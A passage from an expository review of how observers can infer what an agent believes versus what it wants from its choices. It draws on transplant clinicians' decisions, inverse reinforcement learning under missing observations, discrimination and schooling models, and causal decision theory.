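These doctors did not always make good use of what they knew. They admitted 86 per cent of patients and were right 55 per cent of the time, whereas a simple cut-off on the risk score would have been right 79 per cent of the time. But the cut-off would have missed about a quarter of the patients who needed admission, while the doctors missed about 1 per cent.

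An agent can pass this test and still violate mutual observability, because the test does not detect private facts that have no bearing on outcomes, such as the busy theatre. Alur and colleagues also exclude decisions that change the outcome, such as accepting an organ. Patients with transplants may survive more often because the transplants help them, so a link between acceptance and survival would not show that the clinician had private information. Some tests for mistaken beliefs avoid this problem by allowing the agent to have any private information.

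### Facts the agent never saw

The opposite failure occurs when the records contain information the agent did not take in. Suppose organ quality is recorded but the clinician never sees it. The clinician correctly expects an average benefit of +0.15 and, with α = 20 and a threshold of zero, accepts 95 per cent of both good and poor organs. An observer who includes quality in the context infers a perceived effect of +0.15 for each. The true effects are +0.35 and −0.05, so the observer reports that the clinician underrates good organs and overrates poor ones, each by 0.20.

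Both of the observer's estimates are correct this time. The clinician did expect +0.15 in every case, and the estimates of the true effects are right because the clinician's choices were unrelated to quality. The observer's only error is to call the gap between the expected and true effects a misperception.

Medical records often hold far more than doctors have time to read. Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the notes on file when patients arrived at two American emergency departments. In 2022 the median was 359 notes, with 58,662 words in all, and nearly one patient in five had a chart as long as *Moby Dick*. A doctor who sees three new patients an hour has about 20 minutes for each, including examination and treatment.

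In *Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic*, Chen, Hribar and colleagues (2021) used computer logs to find which notes eye doctors opened at 9,775 follow-up visits. Doctors opened a median of one note per visit, and in about half the visits they opened no earlier office note from the eye clinic. Assistants opened more notes and usually began the write-up that the doctor then edited, so doctors may have learned things from notes they never opened.

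The record can also include facts that the agent learned only after choosing. The surgeons declined the three fatty livers before the laboratory figures arrived, so an observer who included those figures in the context would wrongly assume the surgeons had known them when they decided.

It isn't obvious whether inattention counts as a belief. Suppose one clinician reads a note saying that an organ is poor and accepts it anyway, believing that quality makes no difference, while a colleague never opens the note but knows that poor organs do badly. Both accept poor organs as often as good ones, so an observer cannot tell the two clinicians apart by their choices. Both also have a perceived effect, since each expects some benefit from the transplant. But only the clinician who dismissed the note has a false belief about what organ quality does.

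The colleague could have opened the note in seconds, so it was "available" in Chan and colleagues' sense, although it played no part in the decision. It seems best to report such cases separately, as failures to look, because they need a different remedy. The clinician who dismissed the note needs evidence about poor organs, whereas the colleague needs the note to be displayed more prominently. Failing to look may still rest on a belief. Shah and colleagues' result implies that a note is worth reading only if it could change the decision, and the colleague may have assumed that it would not.

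### How much would have to be missing

An observer can ask how much information would have to be missing from the data for the agent to have acted well. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) do this for sequences of decisions in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their motivating example, treatment A is right for patients with low blood pressure and treatment B for those with high. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure and doctors treat everyone correctly, but the data omit blood pressure. An observer using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the doctors choose badly. Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors chose well, and look for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctors' actions appear optimal.

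In practice, they apply the change to the reward. Each sequence n, such as one patient's stay in intensive care, gets a set of numbers zₙ that stand in for whatever is missing. The aim is to

minimise Σₙ ‖zₙ‖ subject to Σₙ,ₜ d(aₙₜ, π*(zₙ, xₙₜ)) ≤ ζ.

Here d is the mismatch between the recorded action at step t and the optimal policy for the inferred reward, and ζ is the total mismatch the observer will tolerate. If every zₙ is zero, the method reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

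Choices alone do not fix the scale of zₙ, any more than they fix the scale of perceived effects. Benac and colleagues set it by spreading bell-shaped bumps, called kernels, over the space of recorded observations. Each number in zₙ raises or lowers the reward for one action near one bump:

r(zₙ, x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) · zₙ,ₖ,ₐ.

The term r̄ is a reward common to all sequences, and κ falls from 1 towards 0 as x moves away from the bump's centre, μₖ. The size of zₙ is the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The method counts this size once per sequence, so one adjustment can explain many decisions without its size being counted again.

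The algorithm first sets every zₙ to zero and fits the common reward, so that the recorded facts explain as much as they can. It then freezes that reward and fits the zₙ, with a penalty on their size. Another penalty keeps the predictions for zₙ = 0 close to those from the initial fit, so that any improvement has to come from the zₙ.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on simulated navigation, a simulator of brain tumour treatment, and real intensive care records. Accuracy is the share of the agent's actions that the fitted policy matches. For navigation, it covers only the places where the hidden information matters.

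| Task | What the observer lacks or has | Accuracy with zₙ = 0 | Accuracy with fitted zₙ | Average size of zₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, which controls one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | Lacks one fact, which controls two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Lacks two facts, each controlling one turn | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Cancer | Has all features but one weak predictor | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
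| Cancer | Has time and two tissue measures | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Cancer | Has time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Has all recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Has time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Has time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

In the navigation tasks, the size of zₙ depended on the number of hidden facts, not on the number of turns they affected. In the cancer simulator, it grew as the researchers hid more features, and the largest adjustments were near the months when ordinary inverse reinforcement learning predicted treatment worst. The intensive care data covered 1,684 stays by patients with low blood pressure. Adding weak predictors to a model that used only the time of the decision barely changed the size of zₙ in these data, while adding all the recorded features more than halved it.

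The gains in accuracy are weak evidence. In the intensive care task, the method has 120 adjustable numbers per stay (30 bumps for each of four actions) to explain about 60 decisions, and it fits those numbers to the same decisions. The sizes are more informative, but Benac and colleagues used one set of demonstrations per experiment and gave no error bars. In the simulations they knew exactly what they had hidden, but nobody knows what the remaining 5.63 in the intensive care data represents. It could be what doctors saw at the bedside, differences between doctors, or mistakes.

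### What a sensitivity analysis can settle

Benac and colleagues compare their method to older econometric analyses of how strong an omitted variable would have to be to overturn a result. For a simple version using the organ example, suppose everyone survives at a rate of 0.60 without a transplant, and let u be the survival rate patients would have had with the organs the clinician declined for them. If u is 0.95, the declined organs were as good as the accepted ones and the clinician wrongly refused half the offers. If u is below 0.60, every refusal may have been right. So for all the refusals to be right, survival with the declined organs must have been at least 0.35 lower than with the accepted ones. An observer could ask transplant surgeons whether organs that look alike on paper ever differ by that much.

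The data fit both explanations, so the answer would be a judgement about plausibility. If the required difference is implausibly large, the agent probably made mistakes, but a modest difference would leave the question open. Benac and colleagues assume that the experts are nearly optimal, so their method cannot by itself show that an expert is wrong. Their zₙ also change the reward, so doctors with different goals could produce the same adjustments as doctors with different knowledge. The method would also be hard to apply to organ offers. If each case involves a single decision, no hidden fact can explain several decisions at once, so the method could not distinguish private knowledge from inconsistency.

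### Recording what the agent saw, and assigning cases at random

Better records of what the agent has seen would reduce the observer's guesswork. Nearly all electronic record systems log who viewed which part of a chart and when, according to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*. Chen and colleagues caution that these logs may miss summary screens and separate imaging systems. Someone may also open a note without reading it.

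Eye tracking measures more closely what the agent took in. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2020), intensive care doctors reviewed charts in front of an inexpensive tracker. The researchers counted an item, such as blood glucose, as viewed if the doctor's gaze rested on it for at least 250 milliseconds. They discarded 44 of 178 cases, some because the doctor's head had moved out of range. These methods help remove from the context facts that the agent never saw, but they can't add what a surgeon learns by touching a liver.

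Random assignment controls for hidden facts without the observer having to record them. Suppose two clinicians receive randomly assigned organ offers for sicker patients, and half the organs are good and half are poor. One clinician is selective and accepts only the good organs, which is 50 per cent of offers. The other is keener and accepts 80 per cent. Both received the same mix of organs, so better offers cannot explain the keener clinician's higher acceptance rate.

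The observer can also learn the true effect of the extra transplants without knowing which organs were poor. Among all patients, with or without transplants, 77.5 per cent of the selective clinician's patients survive the year, compared with 76 per cent of the keener clinician's. The extra 30 transplants per hundred patients therefore lead to 1.5 more deaths, an effect of −0.05 per transplant, which is the effect of a poor organ. The calculation assumes that the keener clinician accepts every organ the selective one would, and that both get the same results from the same organ.

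Real organ offers follow priority rules. In *Choices and Outcomes in Assignment Mechanisms*, Agarwal, Hodgson and Somaini (2020) estimate that donor kidneys in the United States add 9.29 years of life on average, 1.75 more than if they were assigned at random. Comparisons have to allow for this selection, so Agarwal and colleagues model choices and outcomes together and use quasi-experimental variation, meaning differences in treatment that arise almost by chance.

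Even perfect randomisation would not show why the keener clinician accepts poor organs. That clinician may think they help, may be unable to tell that they are poor, or may know that they do slightly more harm than good and still prefer to operate.

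## Separating what the agent believes from what it wants

Under the assumption of perceived optimality, an agent chooses the action it thinks will turn out best. A clinician who knowingly accepts a harmful organ violates this assumption. It combines two claims, that the agent cares only about the outcome in the observer's records, such as one-year survival, and nothing else that differs between the options, and that it acts on its belief about that outcome. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody can test the assumption but consider it very reasonable in medicine, where a violation "would imply malicious intent" because the clinician would be choosing the worse option on purpose.

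### Reasons to turn down a better outcome

A clinician can have decent reasons to choose an option with lower expected survival. Suppose the clinician thinks a transplant would add 0.05 to a patient's chance of surviving the year. The clinician might still decline because the side effects would be severe, the family could not afford the treatment that follows, or the patient does not want the operation. A less admirable reason, though not a malicious one, is that the clinician expects a lawsuit after a death in surgery but not after a death on the waiting list. Conversely, a clinician might accept a transplant that slightly lowers survival in the first year because they expect the patient to live longer after that.

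The clinician may also decline a transplant because livers are scarce. Suppose the clinician believes that a liver would raise this patient's chance of survival by 0.10 and that of the next patient on the list by 0.15. Given that belief, declining does more good. An observer who assumed that the clinician cared only about this patient would wrongly infer from the refusal that the clinician expected the transplant to do harm.

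Some of these motives barely affect the inference. If the burden of surgery counts equally against every transplant, it only raises the threshold β, and acceptance rates still rank the contexts correctly. But motives that vary with the context can make this ranking wrong, for example if sicker patients find surgery harder to bear.

The claim that agents act on their beliefs can also be false. A clinician may follow a hospital rule against transplanting fatty livers while thinking it too strict, or may defer to a senior colleague. Chan and colleagues exclude agents that routinely accept worse outcomes to learn.

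One could defend the remark about malice by letting "outcome" cover everything the clinician values. Perceived optimality would then be a much safer assumption, but τ̃(x) would be the perceived effect on all those things combined. An observer could no longer subtract the true effect on one-year survival from τ̃(x) and call the difference a misperception.

### Accurate beliefs that look mistaken

In the organ example, the true effects are +0.15 for sicker patients and −0.02 for the less sick. Here are two clinicians, both with α = 20:

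| | Perceived effect, sicker | Perceived effect, less sick | Threshold, sicker | Threshold, less sick | Acceptance, sicker | Acceptance, less sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken clinician | +0.05 | +0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 50% | 73% |
| Accurate clinician | +0.15 | −0.02 | 0.15 | −0.07 | 50% | 73% |

The accurate clinician knows the true effects of transplants. This clinician wants a large gain before putting a very sick patient through surgery, but tolerates a small loss in the first year for less sick patients because of the better health they may have later. The resulting acceptance rates are the same as the mistaken clinician's. Showing the accurate clinician the true survival rates would not change them.

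The example works because the threshold can differ between contexts. For any beliefs at all, an observer can set

β(x) = τ̃(x) − logit(π(x)) / α,

and the logistic rule will reproduce the choices perfectly. More data would not help, since each new context brings a new threshold. Outcomes would not help either. They provide information about τ(x), which doesn't appear in the equation.

The same thing happens without the logistic rule. Yamin and colleagues point out that if an agent's utility may depend on the context, an observer can assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does in each context and 0 to everything else. The agent's choices are then optimal even if it has no beliefs. To avoid this, they do not let utility depend on the context, and they treat any part of the agent's decision-making that carries information about the unknown state as belief. They present this as a choice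 of interpretation, because no observation could distinguish such beliefs from preferences that vary with the state.

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) proves a related result about when decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs, such as a judge's decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose every recorded characteristic of a defendant may affect how much the judge minds wrongly releasing or wrongly detaining them. Then the judge's decisions are always consistent with accurate beliefs, as long as the unseen outcomes are compatible with the judge having had useful private information. A judge who releases risky defendants and detains safer ones may simply tolerate more risk from the first group.

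The same problem arises in hiring. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) models an employer who sees each applicant's test score and hires when expected productivity reaches a threshold. With one set of the paper's numbers, the employer estimates productivity by giving a weight of 0.8 to the score and 0.2 to what the employer believes is the average productivity of the applicant's group. Two employers might both believe that men average 5 and set them a threshold of 6, so that a man needs a score of 6.25. One employer keeps the threshold at 6 for women but believes they average 0. The other believes women also average 5 but sets them a threshold of 7. Both employers require women to score 7.5.

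Data on the actual productivity of men and women would show whether the first employer's belief was false, but not which of the two employers had made the decisions. Bohren and colleagues use the term "isodiscrimination curve" for the full set of combinations of beliefs and preferences that produce the same treatment. They also reviewed 105 economics papers published from 1990 to 2018 that tested for discrimination. About 62 per cent discussed whether the cause was taste or belief, but under 7 per cent tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

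### Schooling and its expected returns

Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, sets out the problem for young people deciding whether to stay in education. He writes the choice as c = f(r), where r is the return the person expects from schooling and f is the rule that turns expectations into choices. An economist who observes both c and r can work out f. An economist who observes only c must make assumptions about either r or f to infer the other.

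In a comment published with the paper, the economist Eric Hanushek describes a case where this matters. From the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s, the extra pay that new workers in the United States got for a college education rose from roughly 30 to 70 per cent, but students seemed slow to respond. Enrolment figures are consistent with students not knowing about the change, but also with their knowing about it and caring more about other things.

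Manski uses a small model to show how an economist can confuse what people believe with what they want. Let z be a young person's ability. Schooling changes the logarithm of lifetime income by a + bz on average, and the person's taste for school is k + dz plus individual variation. People enrol if the income gain they expect plus their taste for school is above zero. If they know how income depends on ability, enrolment rises with ability at a rate that depends on b + d. If they cannot observe the abilities of earlier students, they may all expect the same gain, so the rate depends on d alone.

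Now suppose an economist assumes that young people know how ability affects income and that tastes do not vary with ability (d = 0). If the second assumption is right but young people do not know how ability affects income, enrolment is equally common at every level of ability. The economist then wrongly concludes that young people are indifferent to income, although more of them would enrol if schooling began to pay more for everybody.

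An observer who infers beliefs can make the reverse mistake with the same model. If abler people enjoy school more, enrolment rises with ability even when everyone expects the same income. An observer who ignored tastes would conclude that abler people expect schooling to raise their income more.

Experience may also fail to correct mistaken expectations, so it is risky to assume that expectations are accurate. In the model, if more able people like school more, they are more likely to enrol, so the average income of those who enrolled is higher than a typical person could expect from schooling. Each generation expects to earn that average, and those who enrol do earn it on average. Their incomes therefore do not contradict the belief, even though it is wrong for the population as a whole.

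Manski's argument depends on the agent caring about more than the outcome the observer knows about. Young people want a higher income, but they may also like or dislike school. If income were all they wanted, each choice would reveal whether the person expected schooling to pay. Hanushek makes a similar objection, that many of the model's results seem to disappear when tastes do not enter systematically. The argument is therefore strongest where the recorded outcome is only a small part of what the agent cares about. It probably applies less to a transplant clinician than to a teenager, but the example of the accurate clinician above shows that modest differences in thresholds can hide a mistake or look like one.

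Manski's remedy was to ask people what they expect, and Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Eliciting Student Expectations of the Returns to Schooling*, found that even high school sophomores could give meaningful answers as probabilities. Researchers without such data still face the problem. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) reports that researchers who have only admissions data need further assumptions to separate differences in what families want from differences in how strategically they apply. For example, a family may leave a famous school off its list because it dislikes the school or because it expects a rejection.

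### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

An observer can't easily choose between the explanations by simplicity, because it isn't clear which is simpler. The mistaken clinician has one threshold and the accurate clinician has two, but explaining the mistaken clinician also requires an account of where the false beliefs came from.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that favoring simple explanations is not enough, in general, to separate what an agent wants from how it reasons. They divide an agent into a reward R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all of the agent's reasoning and biases. Knowing the agent's full policy is not enough to recover R, because any reward fits the policy when combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always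 produces that policy.

They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations are among the shortest:

- The agent wants nothing and follows its policy regardless.
- The agent wants to do exactly what it does in every situation, and succeeds.
- The agent wants to avoid doing exactly what it does in every situation, and fails every time.

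Each program needs only a description of the policy and a few extra instructions. A realistic account would also have to describe human biases in detail, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price someone will pay for chocolate. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the realistic account to be longer, though they give only an informal argument for this. Their formal results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, since one could design a language that makes any chosen explanation short.

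Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior does not even settle whether the agent wants something or its opposite. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner leaves the policy unchanged and barely changes the length of the program that describes them. A clinician who wants patients to live and chooses treatments that serve that aim would behave just like one who wants them to die and chooses treatments that defeat that aim.

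Fixing the outcome removes many of these possibilities. If the observer knows that the clinician wants patients to survive, that rules out the murderous clinician. But the planner is still unknown, and it includes the agent's false beliefs. The clinician might want patients to live but decide by habit. Or they might be the mirror image of the mistaken clinician, believing that the effects are −0.05 for sicker patients and −0.10 for the less sick, and accepting less often the more benefit they expect. With α = −20 and β = −0.05, this clinician accepts 50 per cent of offers for sicker patients and 73 per cent for the less sick, the same rates as the other clinicians.

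To rule out the mirror image, the observer must assume that α is positive, meaning that the clinician acts on their beliefs rather than against them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because observation alone cannot establish them. This one is easy to accept when the agent is a competent adult. Once the outcome is fixed, their argument therefore threatens the inference much less, though the clinician might still be acting out of habit or following a rule.

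### Fixing the aim by payment or instruction

Experimenters can try to give the agent a single aim. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) re-analyses experiments in which people judged which of two cages a sample came from. The task has a correct answer, and the analysis assumes that people choose the cage they think more likely. The researchers estimated people's beliefs from how often they chose each cage for different samples and prior probabilities.

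Even then, choices can vary for two reasons. People may make errors when they calculate the probability, or they may calculate it consistently and then choose somewhat at random. Both have similar effects on a choice between two options, so it is unclear whether we can tell them apart from the choices alone. The researchers show that the beliefs are identified if we assume that people calculate without error and that all the noise comes from the act of choosing.

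Paying people for accurate judgments also may not remove their other motives. In an experiment by Bohren and colleagues, participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. Employers earned more if the worker they hired had answered more questions correctly. The hired worker received a bonus, so an employer who disliked some group could still have offered less to hire its members.

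Employers offered lower wages to Americans than to Indians, and to women than to men. Americans and Indians performed equally well, and women performed worse than men by more than the wage gap implied. When the researchers asked employers what they expected, the employers greatly underestimated the Americans and thought women did only slightly worse than men. Someone who assumed the employers' expectations were accurate would have concluded that they disliked Americans and men, but mistaken beliefs explained most of the apparent preference for Indians.

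The researchers then told employers the true average scores and asked for offers to ten more workers. The offers moved in the direction expected if employers were correcting false beliefs. Employers who were using a belief only to excuse a dislike would have had little reason to change their offers.

An artificial agent can be told to maximise only survival, but the observer must still check that its choices follow the instruction. Yamin and colleagues consider it hard to justify any particular utility function for a language model, or to give the model credible incentives in a simulation. For example, a medical model that asks a patient too few questions may be overconfident about the diagnosis or may treat questions as a burden on the user. Fixing the aim also changes the situation. A clinician in a paid exercise about survival may think harder about survival than they would when treating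 patients at three in the morning, so the beliefs the observer infers may not be those behind the recorded decisions.

### Features that affect beliefs but not wants

The true scores in the hiring experiment were informative because they could change what employers believed without changing whom they liked. Economists call this sort of assumption an exclusion restriction. To apply one to ordinary records, divide the context into x₀, which may affect both beliefs and wants, and x₁, which may affect only beliefs. The threshold then depends on x₀ alone. Between two cases with the same x₀, any difference in acceptance must come from beliefs, and under the logistic rule

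τ̃(x₀, x₁′) − τ̃(x₀, x₁) = [logit π(x₀, x₁′) − logit π(x₀, x₁)] / α.

Suppose sickness belongs in x₁, so that the clinician applies the same threshold to both groups of patients. The acceptance rates of 50 and 73 per cent then imply that the clinician expects the benefit to be 1/α larger for less sick patients, but the true effect is 0.17 smaller for them. A clinician with accurate beliefs and a single threshold could not have produced these rates for any β and any positive α. With α = 20, such a clinician who accepted 50 per cent of offers for sicker patients would accept about 3 per cent of offers for less sick patients.

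The restriction rules out the accurate clinician in the table because it forbids the two thresholds the example depends on. α and β are still unknown, so the observer learns which of the two perceived effects is larger but not the size of either.

The restriction has to be true, though, and for sickness it may well not be. Surgery could be harder on sicker patients, so clinicians could reasonably require a larger benefit before operating. A donor's age might be a better candidate, since it affects how well the organ will work but presumably not how much the patient dreads the operation. Even then, the restriction could fail if older organs also meant longer hospital stays.

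Rambachan suggests three ways to defend a restriction. Researchers can follow conventions in their field, such as assuming that doctors value a correct diagnosis equally for all patients. They can appeal to legal or social norms about what ought to influence a decision. Or they can try several restrictions and report how the conclusions change. The appeal to norms is the most awkward, because people do not always want what they should. If a judge's choices conflict with a norm-based restriction, the judge either has false beliefs or has preferences that the norm forbids. Such a conflict may justify reviewing the judge's decisions, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

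An exclusion restriction may also be too weak by itself. Nobody knows whether detained defendants would have come to court, so the judge could have had private information that perfectly predicted who would fail to appear. Rambachan therefore combines the restriction with limits on what the missing outcomes could be, and builds a statistical test from the two.

### Changing the options

A third approach is to observe the same agent choosing from many sets of options. Suppose surgeons can offer sicker patients another operation that is as burdensome as a transplant and adds a known amount g to one-year survival. The clinician accepts g as correct, so choices about this operation reveal only what the clinician wants. The mistaken clinician would choose it half the time when g was 0.05, and the accurate clinician when g was 0.15, which are their thresholds for sicker patients. Varying g would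 also reveal α, and the observer could then calculate the perceived effect of a transplant from the acceptance rate.

Duraj (2018) develops the general theory in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*. The agent has a belief about which state of the world will occur and a utility for each possible prize, and both may fluctuate. It picks the option with the highest expected utility from each menu. The observer sees how often the agent picks each option from each menu and which state then occurs. Duraj shows that these data identify the agent's beliefs and tastes, even if the beliefs are wrong, provided that the menus vary enough and the choices satisfy certain axioms. Part of the reason is that when the options' prizes don't depend on the state, the agent's choice depends only on its tastes.

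In one of Duraj's examples, an employer can hire applicants from two groups that are equally likely to succeed at a task. If the employer hires more people from one group, the cause could be a false belief, a preference for that group, or both. An insurance contract could help separate these explanations. If an insurer covered the employer's losses whenever a worker failed, the employer's belief about who would fail should no longer matter, and any remaining gap in hiring would suggest a preference.

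New menus are informative in Duraj's analysis only because it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, so the observer already knows how the agent turns beliefs and tastes into choices. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that watching an agent in more environments need not reveal what it wants, because they place no restrictions on the planner.

The approach has other drawbacks. Few clinicians face a rich enough set of menus, and an operation like a transplant except for its known effect probably does not exist. The agent's private information must not depend on the menu, but it would if a clinician read the chart more carefully when offered an unfamiliar alternative. A prize must also be worth the same in every state. That condition fails when a patient bets on their own survival, since the money is no use to them if they die.

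Duraj also assumes that the agent cannot influence the state, which is a problem when the agent's action is a treatment. Survival cannot be the state, because the transplant is supposed to change it. The pair of potential outcomes, Y(0) and Y(1), would qualify because the clinician's choice does not alter it, but nobody sees both outcomes. Duraj's theory can work with an indirect signal of the state if the signal's reliability is known and does not depend on the menu. A patient's recorded outcome doesn't meet that condition, because the clinician's choice determines which potential outcome it reveals.

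## Whether the agent's belief is about causes or correlations

An observer may know what a clinician wants and infer that the clinician expects transplants to do harm, but not know where that expectation came from. The perceived effect treats the action as an intervention, but the clinician may only have noticed a correlation, that patients with transplants die more often than patients without them. The source of the belief matters for predicting how the clinician will respond to new records, and for finding evidence that would correct a mistake.

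### Two readings of the same records

Write E[Y | do(a)] for the average outcome if someone intervened to give every patient action a. This is the average of the potential outcome Y(a), in a notation that comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Write E[Y | a] for the average outcome among the patients who actually received a. If sickness, x, is the only confounder, then

E[Y | do(a)] = Σₓ P(x) · E[Y | a, x]

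E[Y | a] = Σₓ P(x | a) · E[Y | a, x].

The first formula weights each group by its share of all patients, and the second by its share of the patients who received a.

At the earlier hypothetical centre, half the patients are sicker, and the centre accepts 80 per cent of offers for them and 20 per cent for the less sick. A clinician who has learned about transplants only from this centre's records receives an offer for a patient whose sickness nobody has graded. The perceived effect of accepting is 0.815 − 0.750 = +0.065 if the clinician adjusts for sickness, but 0.776 − 0.840 = −0.064 if the clinician compares the raw survival rates after accepted and declined offers.

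The second clinician also has a causal belief, but it is false. *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) states the assumption that would justify it, which is that the outcome of a given treatment has the same distribution whether somebody imposed the treatment or it came about in the ordinary way. At this centre that assumption holds only within each sickness group, so a clinician who looked only at patients as sick as the one in front of them would get the right answer without thinking about confounding.

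### What one choice cannot show

If the clinician declines the offer, the observer can't tell why. The clinician may have mistaken the correlation for an effect, or may have adjusted correctly, found an effect of +0.065 and wanted at least 0.10. If the observer knew the choice rule exactly, they could calculate that the clinician believed the effect was −0.064. But the clinician could have formed that belief from the correlation or from reading about a trial with poor results.

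The observer can separate the two readings by changing the records while leaving the true effects alone. Here are two clinicians with α = 20 and a threshold of zero, who each see the records of one centre at a time and rely on nothing else:

| Offers the centre accepts, sicker / less sick | Adjusted difference | Raw difference | Acceptance by clinician who adjusts | Acceptance by clinician who does not |
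|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | +0.065 | −0.064 | 79% | 22% |
| 50% / 50% | +0.065 | +0.065 | 79% | 79% |
| 20% / 80% | +0.065 | +0.194 | 79% | 98% |

The centre in the middle row treats both groups alike, so an observer cannot tell the clinicians apart from its records. The observer can tell them apart by comparing the top and bottom rows, without knowing α or β, as long as both stay the same. Any clinician whose acceptance rate rises from the top row to the bottom is responding to the correlation.

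### Bets on what someone observed and what someone imposed

The observer could also keep the records fixed and vary how a patient came to be treated. The observer would ask a clinician to bet on whether a patient who had a transplant at the first centre survived the year, then to make the same bet on a patient whose transplant was decided by a coin flip. A clinician who understands the confounding gives odds based on 0.776 for the first patient and 0.815 for the second. One who mistakes the correlation for an effect uses 0.776 for both.

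*Causality* (Schenone, 2017) builds a general theory on this contrast. The agent first chooses a policy, which fixes some variables and leaves the rest to nature, and then bets on the rest. In Schenone's example, an econometrician bets on whether a Mr Kane earns more than $100,000 a year. Observing that Kane earned a college degree may justify a different bet from forcing him to get one, because the observed degree is also evidence of his ability.

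In this framework, one variable is a direct cause of another if setting the first can change how the agent bets on the second while every other variable is held fixed. Suppose an agent thinks that ability affects earnings only through education. Setting ability at a higher level would then change the agent's bets on earnings when education was free to respond, but not when the policy held education fixed, so ability would not count as a direct cause of earnings.

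Four axioms connect these causes to the agent's probabilities:

- In any group of variables, at least one has no cause within the group, so causation never runs in a circle.
- The causes of a variable always carry information about it. An agent who knew some of the causes would still pay a little to learn the others.
- If neither of two variables causes the other, they are independent once the agent knows the causes of both.
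- Once the agent knows the values of all the causes of a variable, it doesn't matter whether someone observed those values or imposed them.

Schenone proves that the first three axioms hold exactly when a unique causal graph represents the agent's preferences. A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects, with no loops. The fourth axiom holds exactly when the causal effects the agent believes in can be calculated from correlations alone. The theory also assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that no confounder is missing from the list of variables, although the agent may include a placeholder for an unknown one.

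These axioms are advice about how a statistical model should make inferences, and Schenone treats whether people follow them as a separate question. The data would also be hard to get, because the theory requires preferences over every bet under every policy, and hospital records, for example, contain no bets. The coin-flip comparison above requires much less data, but it tests only one arrow.

### Preferences over interventions

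Clinicians care about the result of the intervention itself and do not usually bet money on a bystander's earnings. *Subjective Causality* (Halpern and Piermont, 2024) allows for this by letting the agent's utility depend directly on what happens. The agent ranks all actions that set variables to particular values, including conditional ones such as "if the patient is sicker, transplant; otherwise do nothing". Equations link the variables to each other and to external factors that the agent cannot set.

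The central idea is to test what the agent thinks an action would cause. Suppose a central bank believes that raising interest rates to 5 per cent would push unemployment to 6 per cent. It should then be indifferent between raising rates and raising rates while some imaginary power also sets unemployment to 6 per cent, because it expects the extra step to change nothing. If the bank cares about unemployment, it will not be indifferent to an extra step that sets unemployment to 4 per cent. With enough such comparisons, an observer can reconstruct the equations the bank has in mind.

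Halpern and Piermont show that an agent's preferences satisfy five axioms exactly when those preferences maximise expected utility for some causal model, some probability over external factors and some utility. The first axiom, cancellation, applies when two lists of actions contain the same interventions equally often in every possible situation. The agent then may not prefer every action in one list to its counterpart in the other. Under the second, the agent may be unsure about the external factors but not about the model's equations. Under the other three, every intervention leaves each remaining variable with some value, setting variables to the values they already have changes nothing, and causation has no loops.

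The causal model is unique only if, for every intervention and every other variable, there is just one value to which the imaginary power could set that variable without the agent minding. A clinician who cares only about survival doesn't meet this condition. If the clinician believes a transplant changes the result of a blood test that has no bearing on survival, no choice will reveal that belief. An observer can recover the agent's beliefs about the things it cares about and the steps that lead to them, but not about side effects to which it is indifferent.

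Even then, only the causal model is uniquely determined. Different combinations of probabilities and utilities can still fit the same choices, since a 20 per cent chance of circumstances in which the choice matters by four units has the same weight as a 40 per cent chance of circumstances in which it matters by two. Many of the comparisons would also have to be hypothetical questions, because nobody can set unemployment by decree. With artificial agents, researchers have instead inferred the agent's model of what its actions do from its policies.

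### Choices after different datasets

Ellis and Thysen (2022), in *Subjective Causality in Choice*, generalise the approach of showing a clinician records from different centres. Their agent has a causal graph R in mind, looks at a dataset q, and predicts the result of each action a with Pearl's formula:

q_R(x | do(a)) = Πⱼ q(xⱼ | x_R(j)).

The product covers every variable except the action, and x_R(j) is the values of variable j's direct causes in the graph. The agent takes the frequencies from the data and the arrows from its own beliefs. If the graph's only arrow runs from the action to the outcome, the formula reduces to the raw correlation q(y | a), so the clinician who doesn't adjust for sickness is a special case.

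Ellis and Thysen illustrate the model with a doctor treating Alzheimer's disease. Plaques and tangles are two kinds of protein deposit in the brain, and the doctor has data on 80 simulated patients:

| Patients | Number | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| No plaque, no tangles | 30 | 60% |
| Plaque, no tangles | 10 | 70% |
| No plaque, tangles | 10 | 20% |
| Plaque, tangles | 30 | 30% |

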